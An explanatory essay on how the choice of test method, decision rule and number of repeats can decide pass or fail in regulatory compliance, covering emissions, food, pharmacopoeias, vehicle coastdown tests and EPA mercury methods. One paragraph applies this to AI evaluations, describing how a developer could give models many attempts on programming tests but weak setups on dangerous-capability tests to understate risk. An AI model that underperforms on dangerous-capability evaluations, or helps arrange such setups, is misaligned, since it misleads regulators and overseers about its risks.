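# Mandated reference methods and free choice of test method in compliance measurement

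## How the choice of test method can decide a pass or a fail

Compliance measurement checks whether a product, process or discharge meets a legal requirement. Regulators use it to check the mercury in a factory's waste water, the strength of a medicine or the fuel consumption of a car. Somebody has to decide both the limit and the method, which includes the instrument, how to take the sample, the test conditions, the number of repeats and what to do when results disagree. The firm under test often does the measuring itself or pays the laboratory that does it, and the law often permits more than one method. Method shopping means choosing a procedure, or one result among several, because it favours the party under test.

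Regulators can restrict that choice in several ways. Some name a reference method, against which they judge all other methods. Others allow any method that meets minimum performance requirements. The same problem now also arises in artificial intelligence, where developers mostly choose the tests for their own models.

### The terms of a measurement

A limit is the highest or lowest value that a rule permits. The measurand is the quantity that the measurement is meant to determine. In an example from OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide to pass-or-fail decisions that the International Organization of Legal Metrology publishes, the item is a sample of industrial waste water, the measurand is its concentration of dissolved mercury, and the limit is 10 nanograms per litre. Nobody observes that concentration directly. A chemist reads a signal from an instrument and infers the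 concentration, and a second chemist with another instrument may infer a different one from the same bottle. (Some measurands, such as the weight a powder loses on drying, exist only as the result of a stated procedure.)

Bias is the difference between the average of a method's results and the true value. A kitchen scale that shows 20 grams when empty is biased, and weighing the same flour ten times will not reveal the error. To find bias, a laboratory needs something whose content it already knows. An EU regulation on testing food for PFASs, a family of persistent industrial chemicals, lists three ways to get this: certified reference materials, samples to which the laboratory has added a known amount, and comparisons between laboratories.

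Precision is how close repeated results are to one another, whether or not they are near the truth. The usual measure is the standard deviation. When results follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about two thirds of them fall within one standard deviation of their average and about 95% within two. *Amendments to the Procedural Manual*, from the international food standards body Codex Alimentarius, separates repeatability (precision within one laboratory) from reproducibility (precision between laboratories). If a cook weighs one egg three times and gets 61, 61 and 62 grams, the scale has good repeatability. If three neighbours weigh the same egg and get 57, 61 and 66 grams, reproducibility is poor. The spread between laboratories matters to a firm that can choose its laboratory, because it sets the range of results the firm can choose from.

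The quantitation limit is the lowest level at which a method can report a usable number. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System (NPDES)* (2014), a rule on testing waste water, distinguishes it from the detection limit, the lowest concentration that a laboratory can report with 99% confidence as greater than zero. Between the two limits, a chemist knows that the pollutant is present but cannot say reliably how much there is. One way to estimate the quantitation limit is to multiply the standard deviation of repeated measurements by ten, so an imprecise method tends to be insensitive too.

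The last factor is the decision rule, which sets how a regulator allows for measurement uncertainty when it accepts or rejects an item. Under simple acceptance, the regulator compares the result with the limit and makes no allowance, so an item whose result is almost exactly on the limit has up to a 50% chance of getting the wrong verdict. Guarded acceptance counts the uncertainty against the tested party, which must show a result inside the limit by some margin. Under guarded rejection, the regulator acts only if the result is outside the limit by some margin, which gives the tested party the benefit of the doubt.

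OIML uses speeding tickets to illustrate guarded rejection. The speed limit is 100 km/h, the radar has a standard deviation of 2% of the measured speed, and the police want to be at least 99.9% sure that the driver broke the limit. They should therefore issue tickets only from about 107 km/h. With a radar whose standard deviation is 5%, the threshold rises to about 118 km/h, so a driver measured at 112 km/h would get a ticket with the first radar but not with the second.

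### Choosing a method with a helpful bias

Suppose a permit limits a pollutant to 10 units and the true value is 12, which is a violation. A method that loses a fifth of the pollutant during sample preparation will give 9.6 on average. If its standard deviation is 0.5, its results will cluster tightly around 9.6 and look reliable. A regulator using simple acceptance will detect the violation about 21% of the time, and one who requires a result at least two standard deviations above the limit will detect it about 0.3% of the time.

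Decision rules of the kind described above do not protect against this. OIML's calculations assume that the laboratory has already corrected for every significant systematic error it recognises. A firm with several lawful methods to choose from can get a lower result without falsifying anything if it knows which method reads low. Lighea Speziale, an environmental adviser, and Rod Robinson of Britain's National Physical Laboratory discussed chimney emissions in Envirotech Online in 2022. They wrote that where a permit leaves the choice of standard method open, the uncertainty of a result has to include the systematic differences between the available methods. This makes the stated uncertainty more accurate, but an operator can still pick the low-reading method every time.

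### Choosing an imprecise or insensitive method

An imprecise method helps the tested party only when the decision rule allows for measurement uncertainty in that party's favour. Suppose the limit is still 10 and the true value 12, the method has no bias, and the regulator finds a violation only when the result exceeds the limit by more than two standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the result must exceed 11. The true value is two standard deviations above that threshold, so the regulator detects the violation about 98% of the time. With a standard deviation of 2, the result must exceed 14, which is one standard deviation above the true value, and the regulator detects the violation only about 16% of the time.

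| Standard deviation of the method | Result needed to find a violation | Chance of finding it when the true value is 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | above 11 | 98% |
| 1 | above 12 | 50% |
| 2 | above 14 | 16% |
| 4 | above 18 | 7% |

An imprecise method makes violations harder to establish because it scatters the results and also moves the threshold they must cross. A firm whose true value is exactly 10 runs the same 2.3% risk of a wrongful finding in every row, so the rule protects compliant firms equally well whatever the method, and only non-compliant firms benefit from imprecision.

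If measurement uncertainty counts against the tested party, the incentive reverses. Suppose a compliant firm has a true value of 8 and passes only when its result is at least two standard deviations below the limit of 10. It passes about 98% of the time with a standard deviation of 0.5, but only about 16% of the time with a standard deviation of 2, so it would gladly pay for a more precise method. Under this rule, firms within the law sometimes fail, and regulators who must defend their findings in court tend to avoid it.

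European food law, by contrast, applies measurement uncertainty in the company's favour. Under *Commission Regulation (EC) No 333/2007* (2007), officials reject a batch of food only if the result exceeds the limit "beyond reasonable doubt". The Dutch public health institute, RIVM, explains that food complies if the result minus the measurement uncertainty is below the limit. Since 1 April 2026, the Dutch food safety authority has also let companies subtract the uncertainty in their own checks.

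Regulators of factory chimneys in England and Wales make the same deduction, and the government's guidance, *Monitoring stack emissions*, includes a worked example. The limit for particulates is 10 milligrams per cubic metre, the measured value is 11 and the uncertainty is 15%, or 1.65 milligrams. Subtracting the uncertainty leaves 9.35, which the regulator treats as approaching the limit, not breaching it. If the reading were the same but the uncertainty were 5%, the adjusted value would be 10.45 and the plant would probably be in breach.

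The regulator normally accepts the uncertainty that the testing organisation states, up to a maximum for each pollutant, and investigates when the stated figure is higher. Because the uncertainty is deducted from the reading, poorer measurement still helps the operator, but only up to that maximum. For sulphur dioxide, the maximum is 20% with one standard method and 15% with another. If the limit is 100 and the reading is 120, deducting 20% gives 96, which passes, and deducting 15% gives 102, which fails. If laboratories work at those maximums, the choice between two approved methods could therefore decide whether an operator near the limit passes or fails.

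Speziale and Robinson warned in Envirotech Online that deductions of this kind could encourage a preference for poor laboratories over good ones. They added that the problem is worse when a laboratory overstates its uncertainty, which is easier than measuring badly and harder to notice. A fixed deduction, the same for every method, would remove this incentive. The European Commission was leaning against that in November 2024, when officials described their plans for an EU-wide compliance method in a letter, *Article 15a of the IED 2.0* (2024). They proposed to subtract the actual uncertainty of each measured value and to use the maximum permissible uncertainty only to check whether the measurement is acceptable. This is fairer in one respect to a plant with a good laboratory, since its deduction is no larger than the evidence warrants, but a plant with a worse laboratory still gets a larger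 deduction.

An insensitive method can hide a violation. If the limit is 10, the true value is 12 and the method cannot quantify anything under 20, the laboratory can truthfully report "below 20", and the regulator has no number to compare with the limit. EPA had approved several methods for many water pollutants, some far more sensitive than others. For mercury, some states had set water quality criteria below what the older approved methods could detect. The agency wrote that it had not expected applicants to choose an insensitive method, "thereby masking the presence of a pollutant", when a better one was available. In 2014 it began requiring applicants to use a sufficiently sensitive method.

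### Repeating the test and reporting the best result

Selective reporting can turn a fail into a pass even when the method is unbiased and the decision rule is not generous. Each result can be genuine, but choosing which one to submit introduces bias. If an unbiased method gives normally distributed results, the lowest of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the true value, the lowest of five 1.16 and the lowest of ten 1.54. Each additional result lowers the expected minimum further, but by a smaller amount. In the table, the true value is again 12, the standard deviation is 2, and the regulator applies the limit of 10 with no allowance for uncertainty.

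| Number of tests | Average distance of the lowest result below the truth, in standard deviations | Average lowest result | Chance that at least one result is below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12.0 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 10.3 | 40% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 9.7 | 58% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8.9 | 82% |

With a standard deviation of 0.5, reporting the lowest of ten results does not work, because even that result would average 11.2. So a firm that plans to report its best result has another reason to prefer an imprecise method.

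Repeating a test is good practice in itself. The average of ten results has a standard deviation about a third as large as that of a single result, here 0.63 instead of 2. A regulator who receives that average and acts only if it exceeds the limit by two standard deviations will catch the violation about 88% of the time. If the firm submits only the lowest of the ten results and the regulator treats it as a single test, the violation will almost always go undetected. The regulator cannot tell from the final figure how many tests were run, and so needs either a record of every test or a rule, fixed beforehand, on how many to run and how to combine them.

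The US case against the carmakers Hyundai and Kia was partly about how they had tested their cars. To test a car indoors, engineers run it on rollers and set the rollers' resistance to match the car's road load, the total force that slows it on a level road. They find the road load with a coastdown test, in which they let the car roll in neutral from high speed on a track and time how quickly it slows. If the road load is understated, the car burns less fuel on the rollers than it would on the road. EPA's *Hyundai and Kia Clean Air Act Settlement* (2014) reports that the companies chose favourable results over average ones from a large number of tests. It adds that they tested only in a temperature range in which their cars rolled farther, prepared the tyres for the best results, and in some cases relied mostly on runs with a tailwind.

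EPA found the discrepancy in 2012 by running its own coastdown tests on production cars. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Reaches Settlement with Hyundai And Kia*, Hyundai and Kia had overstated fuel economy by one to six miles per gallon, depending on the model. They paid a $100 million penalty covering close to 1.2 million vehicles. In the consent decree published by EPA (2014), they denied the violations, maintained that they had followed the coastdown regulations and admitted no liability, so no court ruled on how they had selected their data. The government's account describes both testing with a tailwind, which biases every run, and selecting the best runs, which takes advantage of the variation among them.

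### Which result the tested party wants

Whether a high or low result is favourable depends on what the number is for. Given ten results to choose from, a carmaker would report the highest fuel-economy figure, while a factory that discharges waste water would report the lowest pollutant figure. The factory benefits from a low figure even before it has a limit to meet, because EPA and the states use the data in a permit application to decide whether the permit needs a limit for that pollutant.

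Under a plain limit, a firm gains from a better number only if it might otherwise fail, so a plant far below its limit has little reason to look for a more favorable test method. Carmakers in the US scheme, by contrast, earned one tradable credit for each metric ton of greenhouse gases by which their fleets beat the standard, so every improvement in the figure had value. EPA estimated that the 4.75 million credits Hyundai and Kia forfeited were worth more than $200 million.

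A developer of AI models may want high scores on some tests and low scores on others. A high score in programming or mathematics helps sell the model, while a low score on a test of dangerous capability, such as help with making a weapon, may spare the developer costly safeguards or a delayed release. The developer could give the model good tools and many attempts on the programming test, but few tools and a single attempt on the weapons test. A regulator who guards only against inflated scores would miss scores that are too low. These incentives do not prove that a given developer behaves this way, and a developer that fears liability or wants to know its own risks has reasons to test thoroughly.

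### Three positions

People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about the remedy. Some would name one method in the law, so that every firm faces the same bias and scatter. Others would set performance criteria, meaning minimum requirements for accuracy, precision or sensitivity, and let firms use any method that meets them. Codex Alimentarius lets the committees that write its food standards either propose a particular method or develop criteria that any method must satisfy. A third group would let other evidence override the official test, whether or not the law names the method, so that a pass would not protect a firm whose product demonstrably fails in use.

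Much of the disagreement is about facts. Free choice of method matters little if the lawful methods for a given measurand nearly always agree, but it can decide many cases near the limit if they differ by 20%. Firms have an incentive to shop for better results, but neither that incentive nor the Hyundai and Kia case shows how often they do it. The argument for a single method depends on whether fixing the procedure stops manipulation rather than moving it into details the procedure leaves open, such as the weather on the day of a coastdown. It also depends on whether the procedure measures what the law is meant to control, and will still do so as products change. Performance criteria work only if regulators can check a laboratory's claims about its own bias and precision. The argument for letting other evidence override the official test depends on whether that evidence is reliable enough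 to convict a firm that passed, and predictable enough for an honest firm to know beforehand whether it complies.

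## The case for naming one method in the law

Supporters of a single official method want the law to fix the procedure as well as the limit. If every firm uses the same test, a regulator can compare their results directly, and any bias in the method affects them all in much the same way. A firm can run the official test on its own product before an inspector does, so it knows how the regulator will judge it. Firms also cannot pick a method because it gives low readings. Supporters also argue that a numerical limit means little without the method regulators used to set it.

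Medicines regulators rely on pharmacopoeias, which are books of official quality standards and tests. Without a clear rule on which pharmacopoeia to use, staff at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to give companies conflicting advice. FDA's *Acceptability of Standards from Alternative Compendia (BP/EP/JP)* (2007), an instruction to the staff who assess drug applications, records that some assessors told companies to use the standards in the United States Pharmacopeia (USP), while others accepted British, European or Japanese ones. Staff may now accept a foreign standard that is equivalent or better, but the applicant has to acknowledge the USP standard as official.

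USP, which publishes the US pharmacopoeia, bases its case on predictability in *Quality standards and regulatory predictability* (2026). It expects companies that rely on its methods to face fewer questions from FDA and a lower risk of delay. USP has an interest in this argument because it sells access to those methods, but the conflicting advice inside FDA suggests that unpredictability was a real problem.

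### Why a limit and its method belong together

Changing the test method can change how strict a legal limit is, even if the number in the law stays the same. Regulators often set a limit by measuring what well-run plants already achieve. Suppose ten such plants average 8 units by method A, and the regulator sets the limit at 10 to allow for ordinary variation. Method B recovers more of the pollutant and gives readings 20% higher. A plant with a reading of 8.5 by method A would have a reading of 10.2 by method B and break the law, although nothing about the plant has changed.

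Codex Alimentarius faced this problem in 2026 with moisture in omega-3 oils made from microbes. Christophe Leprêtre reports that its committee on methods was considering two procedures, one that heats the oil to 103°C and one that heats it to 130°C. It gave the committee on fats and oils the choice of writing two requirements, each with its own temperature and numerical limit, or keeping one requirement and choosing one method. It did not offer the option of a single limit that could be tested at either temperature.

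Naming one method also gives companies fair notice. A company that has built its controls around the official test can reasonably object if the government uses a different test to convict it. In the Kaiser Steel case, a US court held the government to the test named in the rule.

The argument is weaker when a limit comes from evidence about harm. If doctors know the dose of mercury that damages the nervous system, the limit is meant to restrict the mercury itself, and a method that loses a fifth of it gives the wrong result. Even then, the studies behind the limit also relied on some method to measure the dose, and a regulator who changes the test method should check whether those measurements had the same bias as the old one.

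### The four Codex types

Codex standards mainly serve governments and traders, who need to agree on whether a shipment complies. The *Codex Alimentarius Commission Procedural Manual* (2023), from FAO and WHO, the two United Nations agencies that run Codex, sorts methods of analysis into four types. The *Comprehensive guidance for the process of submission, consideration and endorsement of methods*, from the Codex committee on methods (CCMAS), sets out which types can appear together for the same food and requirement.

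| Type | Role | Codex examples | What can accompany it |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, defining | Its result is the accepted value by definition | Loss on drying, Howard mould count | No Type II or III method |
| II, reference | Settles disputes and calibrates other methods | Potentiometric method for halides | Any number of Type III methods |
| III, alternative approved | Control, inspection and regulation | Volhard or Mohr method for chlorides | Must have a Type II method beside it |
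| IV, tentative | In traditional use or newly introduced, but not yet shown to meet the criteria | Chlorine by X-ray fluorescence | Any other type, if the committee finds it useful |

An older version of the Codex list of methods, Codex Alimentarius' *CODEX STAN 234-1999* (1999), includes both a Type II and a Type III method for the sweetener cyclamate. The Type II method is liquid chromatography, which separates the ingredients of a sample before measuring them. The Type III method is spectrophotometry, which measures how much light the sample absorbs. A laboratory can therefore check drinks with a spectrophotometer, but if an importer contests the result, the result from liquid chromatography prevails.

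CCMAS expects all the Type III methods for a requirement to lead to the same verdict, compliant or non-compliant. To choose the Type II method among them, it prefers one that laboratories have validated on the food in question, with the best selectivity and precision. (Codex can also replace named Type II and III methods with numerical criteria, which it cannot do for Type I.)

A Type I method has no approved alternative because the method defines the quantity being measured. To find loss on drying, a technician weighs a sample, heats it in a prescribed way and weighs it again. The lost weight is mostly water, but it includes anything else that evaporated, and some water may remain bound in the material. A hotter oven usually drives off more. The end point is also a convention. USP's *Testing Practices and Procedures* defines drying to constant weight as drying until two consecutive weighings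 differ by no more than 0.50 milligrams per gram of sample. A technician who stopped when they differed by 5 milligrams per gram would usually report a smaller loss.

The result of a Howard mould count also depends on the size of the microscope field. An analyst spreads tomato purée or a similar product on a special slide and examines a set number of circular fields of a fixed size. The result is the percentage of fields that contain more than a certain length of mould filament. Suppose, to simplify, that a single filament makes a field positive and that filaments lie at random, with one for every two fields on average. About 39% of the fields will be positive. If the fields had twice the area, about 63% would be positive. Both percentages are correct, but the purée would meet a 50% limit with the smaller fields and exceed it with the larger ones.

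Bias therefore has no meaning for a Type I method, because the true value is whatever the procedure yields when a laboratory follows it correctly. Laboratories can still follow it incorrectly, and a firm that must use the method may still be able to choose who does the analysis. AOAC INTERNATIONAL's *AOAC Official Method 984.29* (2023) advises analysts who count mould to learn the cell structure of the product first, because stray plant, animal and synthetic fibres make misidentification much more likely.

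A defining method is also hard to replace. Leprêtre describes a dispute over protein in quinoa. Peru argued that an existing Type IV method was robust enough to become Type I and serve in official controls. The committee refused, partly because another method was about to undergo validation and a Type I listing could make it difficult to switch. Codex can replace a Type I method through a procedure that includes a review, a transition period and a fixed changeover date. Until that date, everyone has to use the old method, including laboratories that already have a better one.

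### Alternatives to the official test of a medicine

Medicines regulators use a looser arrangement, in which manufacturers can choose their everyday test but the official test decides disputes. For example, the United States pharmacopoeia's entry for a tablet, called a monograph, might require a batch to contain 95 to 105% of the labelled dose and describe a chemical assay for measuring it. The manufacturer might prefer to scan the tablets with infrared light, which takes seconds and leaves them intact.

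The company must first validate the scan by showing experimentally that it is accurate, precise and specific enough for the job. It must also compare the scan with the official assay. This is a separate task because a method can meet all its own performance targets and still disagree with the official one, as *New Ph. Eur. Chapter Comparability of Alternative Analytical Procedures* points out about the European rules. EDQM, the European directorate that publishes the European Pharmacopoeia, adds that the two procedures must remain comparable for as long as the company uses the alternative.

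The company can then release batches on the scan alone. FDA's *Performance of Tests for Compendial Requirements on Compendial Products* (1980) makes two exceptions. A company must use the official (compendial) method if it has committed to doing so, for example in its drug application, or if no other test is appropriate. In a dispute over whether the drug meets the standard, FDA applies that method "as the referee test".

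Suppose the scan gives 95.6% and the company sells the batch, but an FDA laboratory later runs the official assay and gets 94.7%. The batch fails, even if the scan is more accurate. A careful company will therefore leave a margin when it uses the scan. If the scan reads one percentage point higher than the assay on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of half a point, the company needs a scan result of 97% to be about 98% sure that the batch would pass the assay. So the official test affects every batch, even in a factory that rarely runs it.

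Under the U.S. Code, a drug is adulterated if its strength, quality or purity falls below the standard in the official compendium, as determined by the compendium's own tests. FDA's *Interference with Compendial Tests* (2012) concludes from this that a drug is adulterated if the manufacturer adds an ingredient that interferes with the official test, "even if the product is fully compliant under other methods of analysis". This rule can penalise a sound medicine whose stabiliser happens to interfere with the test, but it also prevents a firm from disabling the official test and then defending itself with results from another.

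The statute provides a remedy when an official test proves inadequate, as the tests for the blood thinner heparin did. Under the U.S. Code's *Adulterated drugs and devices*, the health secretary must report the problem to the body that revises the compendium. If that body does not prescribe an adequate test within a reasonable time, the secretary must prescribe one by regulation. Either way, the new test is set by a public rule, so FDA cannot simply choose another method for one company.

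### How the US and European wording differ

The US and European pharmacopoeias both allow alternative methods but treat the official ones as decisive. Section 6.30 of the general notices in the 35th edition of the US pharmacopoeia lets a firm use a validated alternative that gives "equivalent or better results", but only results from the official procedures are "conclusive". The European rule, as EDQM restates it, requires an alternative to allow "an unequivocal decision" on whether the product would comply if tested by the official procedure. In cases of "doubt or dispute", the official procedures are "alone authoritative".

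The difference matters when a method is more accurate than the official one and sometimes disagrees with it. Such a method could qualify as better under the US wording, though its results would not be conclusive. It would have difficulty qualifying under the European wording, which requires an alternative method to predict the official verdict, including any errors in it.

Europe also requires a firm to get the competent authority's agreement before using an alternative method. Pharmaceutical Technology's *Regulatory Sourcebook* (2020) reports no other known pharmacopoeia or regulator with that requirement. The difference may be smaller in practice, since FDA holds American firms to the methods they commit to in their applications.

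Both pharmacopoeias change often, but the arrangement has been stable. USP's 2026 guidance still describes section 6.30 as permitting validated alternatives that are equivalent or better, and the latest proposal to revise USP's *General Notices and Requirements*, based on the text official in August 2025, would change two other sections. Revised European general notices took effect on 1 January 2026 with European Pharmacopoeia's *New content issue 12.1* (2025). The European wording quoted above predates that revision, so a firm that relies on the exact phrasing should check the issue now in force. According to TSO's *European Pharmacopoeia*, that is issue 12.3, which has applied since 1 July 2026.

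A method can keep its official status after it has lost its technical advantage. USP's *Chapter for endotoxin testing using non-animal derived reagents published for early adoption* (2024) announced new tests for bacterial toxins in sterile medicines that use no animal-derived reagents. Although USP had written these tests itself, it classed them as alternatives to the existing one. A company that adopted them early had to validate them, and the older test's results remained decisive.

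### A referee method for paint

American air-pollution rules also name one method, EPA's Method 24, for testing the coatings that carmakers spray on vehicles. These coatings release volatile organic compounds (VOCs), solvent vapours that contribute to smog. Method 24 measures the VOC content by heating a small sample, weighing what it loses, and subtracting water and any solvents the law exempts. The method closely resembles loss on drying, so the result depends partly on the oven.

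A paint manufacturer can also calculate VOC content from the amount of solvent in its recipe. *Reference methods and procedures* (Code of Federal Regulations, 1980) accepts such formulation data as an alternative to Method 24, which saves a car plant from testing every delivery. In a dispute, however, "Method 24 shall be the referee method". An inspector who doubts a recipe can take a one-litre sample and have it tested, and the plant cannot use a lower figure from the recipe to contest the result.

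### How a prescribed vehicle test works

A car uses more fuel in the cold, with a roof box or with an impatient driver, so an official consumption figure has to come from a stated procedure. The European Union has used the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure, or WLTP, since 2017. Like the US test, it begins outdoors with a coastdown, which engineers run in both directions to reduce the effect of wind and slope.

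The force that slows the car is its mass multiplied by its deceleration. If a car of 1,500 kilograms takes 8 seconds to slow from 85 to 75 km/h, it is losing about 0.35 metres per second every second, and the resisting force is about 521 newtons (ignoring the small extra effect of the spinning wheels). If it takes 8.4 seconds, the force is about 496 newtons, or 5% less. Engineers repeat the calculation at a range of speeds and fit a curve:

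F = f₀ + f₁v + f₂v²

Here F is the resisting force and v is the speed. The constant f₀ mostly reflects the rolling resistance of the tyres, and f₂ mostly reflects air resistance, which grows with the square of the speed.

The test then moves indoors, where technicians set the rollers, known as a chassis dynamometer, to match this curve. A driver watches a screen and follows a fixed trace that prescribes the speed for every second of a half-hour drive. For most cars the trace covers about 23 kilometres in four phases and reaches 131 km/h. The laboratory collects the exhaust and calculates carbon dioxide and fuel consumption from it.

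No driver can follow a trace perfectly, so the procedure allows a deviation of 2 km/h, with one second's leeway in timing. Driving 2 km/h below a target of 120 km/h reduces air resistance by about 3%. Later amendments also limited the deviation over the whole drive. The tester has some freedom over the weather and the tyres in the coastdown too, as the Hyundai and Kia case showed, so naming one procedure still leaves smaller choices within the test. It also does not guarantee that the official figure matches consumption on the road, a difference known as the real-world gap.

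### Sole, default and referee methods

"The official method" can mean any of three legal arrangements. Under a sole method, no other result counts for any purpose, as with Codex Type I methods and the vehicle test. A default method applies unless the regulator approves something else, as in the US coating rule, which requires Method 24 "or an equivalent or alternative method approved by the Administrator". Under a referee method, the firm chooses its own everyday method, but the referee method applies when someone contests a result. One procedure can be both default and referee, as Method 24 is for coatings.

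A buyer can use a contract to make the referee method the only method allowed for the batches it buys. FDA's 1980 policy notes that the military's purchasing office could insist that suppliers use only the official methods and test every batch for every requirement in the monograph.

The three arrangements offer different protection against the kinds of method shopping described earlier.

| Arrangement | Choosing a low-reading method | Choosing an imprecise or insensitive method | Reporting the best of several results |
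|---|---|---|---|
| Sole method | Blocked | Blocked, though the official method may itself be imprecise | Open, unless the procedure fixes the number of runs and how to combine them |
| Default method | Blocked if the regulator demands proof of agreement before approving an alternative | Blocked if the regulator also checks precision and the quantitation limit | Open, unless the procedure fixes the number of runs and how to combine them |
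| Referee method | Blocked only if someone retests | Blocked only if someone retests | Blocked if someone else takes and tests a fresh sample |

Of the three, a sole method best prevents firms from choosing between procedures, but on its own it does not stop a firm from repeating the official test and submitting the best result. The rule has to address that separately. The US coating rule begins to do so for Method 25, its test of exhaust gases, by specifying three runs of at least an hour each. A referee method is weaker from day to day, but it has the advantage that the regulator makes a new measurement and the firm has no say in which result to report.

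### Whether anyone retests

A referee method deters nobody if officials never use it. Suppose a manufacturer gains $50,000 by selling a batch that would fail the official test, and loses $5 million if a regulator finds out. Selling the batch is profitable on average if the chance of discovery is below 1%. If officials retest one batch in 500, the expected loss is only $10,000. For a manufacturer that does this repeatedly, the chance of at least one retest rises to about 18% over 100 such batches and about 63% over 500.

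A single public method lets outsiders check a manufacturer's product without needing its private procedure. According to USP's *FAQs*, an official medicine must meet the standard whenever anyone tests it, from production until its expiry date, but USP leaves it to manufacturers, buyers and regulators to decide whether and when to test. A hospital or a competitor could therefore buy a box, run the published assay and take a bad result to FDA.

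EDQM coordinates a standing network of official medicines laboratories, in 34 European member states and seven countries outside Europe, that retest products already on the market. They also carry out emergency tests, for example when patients report adverse reactions (EDQM, 2025). The laboratories choose their planned tests according to risk, so a suspicious product is more likely to be tested than an average batch. Deterrence depends on the share of batches retested, which cannot be inferred from the size of the network.

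Retesting also requires that the original sample, or an equivalent one, still be available. Tablets keep for years, and a litre of paint can be sent to another laboratory. Cars of the same model remain on sale, so EPA could repeat the coastdown tests on Hyundai and Kia vehicles. Gas that has left a chimney can't be retested, and a new measurement would be taken on a different day, perhaps with different fuel and a plant manager who knows that inspectors are present. For such emissions, a referee method gives little protection unless officials attend the original test or the plant keeps a continuous record. A regulator without either safeguard has a stronger reason to fix the method for every measurement.

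## The case for setting performance requirements and leaving the method open

A law that names one method keeps that method in use after better ones appear. In 1974, EPA approved two methods for mercury in water that could quantify it down to 200 parts per trillion. By 2002, it had approved another that could quantify it down to 0.5 parts per trillion. If the rule had accepted only a 1974 method, a laboratory using the newer method could have measured mercury at these lower levels, but its results would have had no legal effect until someone amended the rule.

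Supporters of performance requirements want the law to specify how good a measurement must be and let the laboratory choose the technique. They point out that a method that works on clean river water may fail on waste from a paper mill, and that a large laboratory can afford a machine that a small one cannot. An open rule also gives manufacturers a reason to build better instruments. For example, the US reference method for fine particles in air produces one filter result per day, while some newer monitors report every hour, so an agency can warn residents while smoke is still in the air.

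These arguments support a choice only among methods that meet performance criteria. The criteria are meant to exclude the worst methods, such as one that loses half the pollutant or cannot detect it at the legal limit. How well the criteria protect the public depends on how strict they are, what they cover and who checks the laboratory's claims.

### Criteria in place of a named method

When Codex Alimentarius replaces a Type II or Type III method with numerical criteria, the committee responsible for the food submits the method and its performance data to the committee on methods. That committee examines the method's validation results and sets minimum values, which replace the method in the food standard. Any method that meets these values is acceptable.

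Besides precision, the Codex Alimentarius criteria cover recovery (the share of the substance in a sample that the method extracts and measures), selectivity (how well it distinguishes the substance from others), linearity, the foods and concentrations the method suits and, where relevant, its detection and quantitation limits. The precision figures must come from collaborative trials, in which several laboratories test the same material. A laboratory therefore cannot qualify a method just by stating a small uncertainty for it.

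When there is no similar method to compare with, Codex can judge precision against the Horwitz equation. William Horwitz and colleagues proposed it in 1980 after noticing that results from different laboratories scatter more as the concentration falls. AgroParisTech's *The Horwitz equation* describes it as purely empirical and based on trials with mycotoxins, which are poisons made by moulds. The equation is:

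RSD (%) = 2^(1 − 0.5 log₁₀ C)

RSD is the standard deviation between laboratories as a percentage of the concentration, and C is the concentration as a decimal fraction. For a contaminant at 1 milligram per kilogram, C is 10⁻⁶ and its logarithm is −6. The exponent is therefore 1 + 3 = 4, and the predicted RSD is 2⁴, or 16%. Each hundredfold fall in concentration doubles the RSD.

With the predicted scatter of 16% at 1 milligram per kilogram, two competent laboratories testing the same food would differ by more than about 0.45 milligrams per kilogram one time in twenty. Analysts commonly accept a method with up to twice the predicted scatter, here 32%. If the limit is 1 milligram per kilogram and the regulator makes no allowance for uncertainty, a food with a true value of 1.2 would pass about 11% of the time when the standard deviation is 0.16 and about 27% of the time when it is 0.32. A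 firm in breach would therefore be more likely to pass if it chose the less precise of two acceptable methods.

The equation describes what laboratories have achieved, which may not be what a particular limit needs. Codex's numerical criteria also assume a single substance. An information document from the Codex Alimentarius Commission warns that they can be inappropriate when a limit applies to the sum of several. For example, a limit of 3 units might apply to the total of four toxins, and a method might be unable to quantify less than 1 unit of each. A food with 0.9 units of each would exceed the limit, with 3.6 units in total, but the laboratory could not quantify any of them.

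### Mercury that the approved methods could not see

The US rules on waste water show the problem with a list of approved methods that has no adequate minimum performance requirement. Dischargers generally had to use an EPA-approved method, but the approved methods for mercury differed in sensitivity by a factor of 400. The table uses the figures that Hanlon (2007) gave to EPA's regional offices in *Analytical Methods for Mercury in National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System (NPDES) Permits*. A part per trillion in water is about one nanogram per litre.

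| Method | Year approved | Quantitation limit (parts per trillion) | Can measure at 12, a common state criterion for aquatic life | Can measure at 1.3, the Great Lakes criterion for wildlife |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 245.1 and 245.2 | 1974 | 200 | No | No |
| 1631E | 2002 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 245.7 | 2007 | 5.0 | Yes | No |

A factory discharging mercury at 150 parts per trillion into the Great Lakes basin would be at 115 times the wildlife criterion. With Method 245.1, it could truthfully and lawfully report that it had not detected mercury. The permit writer would then lack the evidence needed to put a mercury limit in the permit, so the discharge would not violate the permit.

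EPA first approved a version of Method 1631 in 1999. David Maurer of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, told a House subcommittee that the method had revealed for the first time many facilities discharging mercury above the water quality criteria (Maurer, 2008, *Great Lakes Initiative*). The number of Great Lakes permits with mercury limits rose from 185 in May 2005 to 292 in November 2007, and officials attributed the increase to the new method. The discharges did not necessarily stop, however. Michigan had 136 permits with mercury limits but had also granted 136 variances, which let facilities exceed those limits.

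These figures do not show how many dischargers chose the older methods to hide something. Many may have kept using a familiar, approved test. But because the approved list had no sensitivity requirement, it protected both groups equally.

James Hanlon, who directed EPA's wastewater office, tried to close the gap with a memo in 2007. He advised permit authorities to treat an application as incomplete if its mercury data came from an insufficiently sensitive method. He also told EPA's regional offices to consider objecting to state permits that relied on such data. But the memo was not binding, and some states doubted that existing regulations clearly let them prescribe a method. EPA's 2014 rule made the requirement binding and extended it to other pollutants.

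Under the rule, an approved method is sufficiently sensitive if it can quantify the pollutant at or below the relevant water quality criterion or permit limit. In a permit application, a less sensitive method also qualifies if the discharge contains enough of the pollutant for that method to measure it. If no approved method can quantify the pollutant at the criterion, the discharger must use the most sensitive one available.

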